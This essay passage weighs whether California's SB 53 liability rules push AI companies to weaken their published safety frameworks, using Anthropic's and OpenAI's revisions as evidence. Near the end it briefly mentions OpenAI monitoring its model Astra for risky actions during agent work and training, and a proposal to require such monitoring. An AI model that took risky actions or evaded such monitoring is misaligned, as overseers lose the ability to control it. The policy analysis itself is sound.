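If companies can be sued over what they promise, they may promise less. The LessWrong discussion of *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* raises this worry about the law's ban on misleading statements, since a company that says nothing about catastrophic risk can't mislead anyone about it. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith should make this less likely, but a cautious lawyer might still advise silence. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex suggests that vague wording is also safer than a precise promise.

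Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence for the objection. In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law and said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the voluntary policy. Because Anthropic kept the two documents apart, the legal duty to follow a published framework probably never applied to its best-known pledge. The ban on misleading statements still covers what the company says about either document.

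But companies were weakening their promises before they faced this liability. In April 2025, five months before SB 53 became law, OpenAI revised its framework to allow the release of "high risk" models if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It had previously promised to release nothing above "medium risk", according to Fortune (2025). The new version also let OpenAI consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic gave reasons unrelated to liability for its own retreat, including competition and the difficulty of measuring what its models could do. There are too few companies, under too many other pressures, to tell from the revisions how much of the change the law caused.

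OpenAI was already subject to SB 53 when it added safeguards in response to the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting its framework, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also said it now monitored Astra for risky actions whenever the model worked as an agent, including during training. An embarrassing failure can evidently push a company to promise more, even when it could be sued for breaking the new promises.

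Legislators could keep companies from promising too little by setting minimum rules. Later that month, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models for serious incidents during training and testing. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control company, as warning that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors with less money to spend on compliance, though he also thought the protections might be necessary. If California adopted the rules, OpenAI could no longer drop its monitoring by editing its framework, and rivals that had never promised to monitor their models would have to start.
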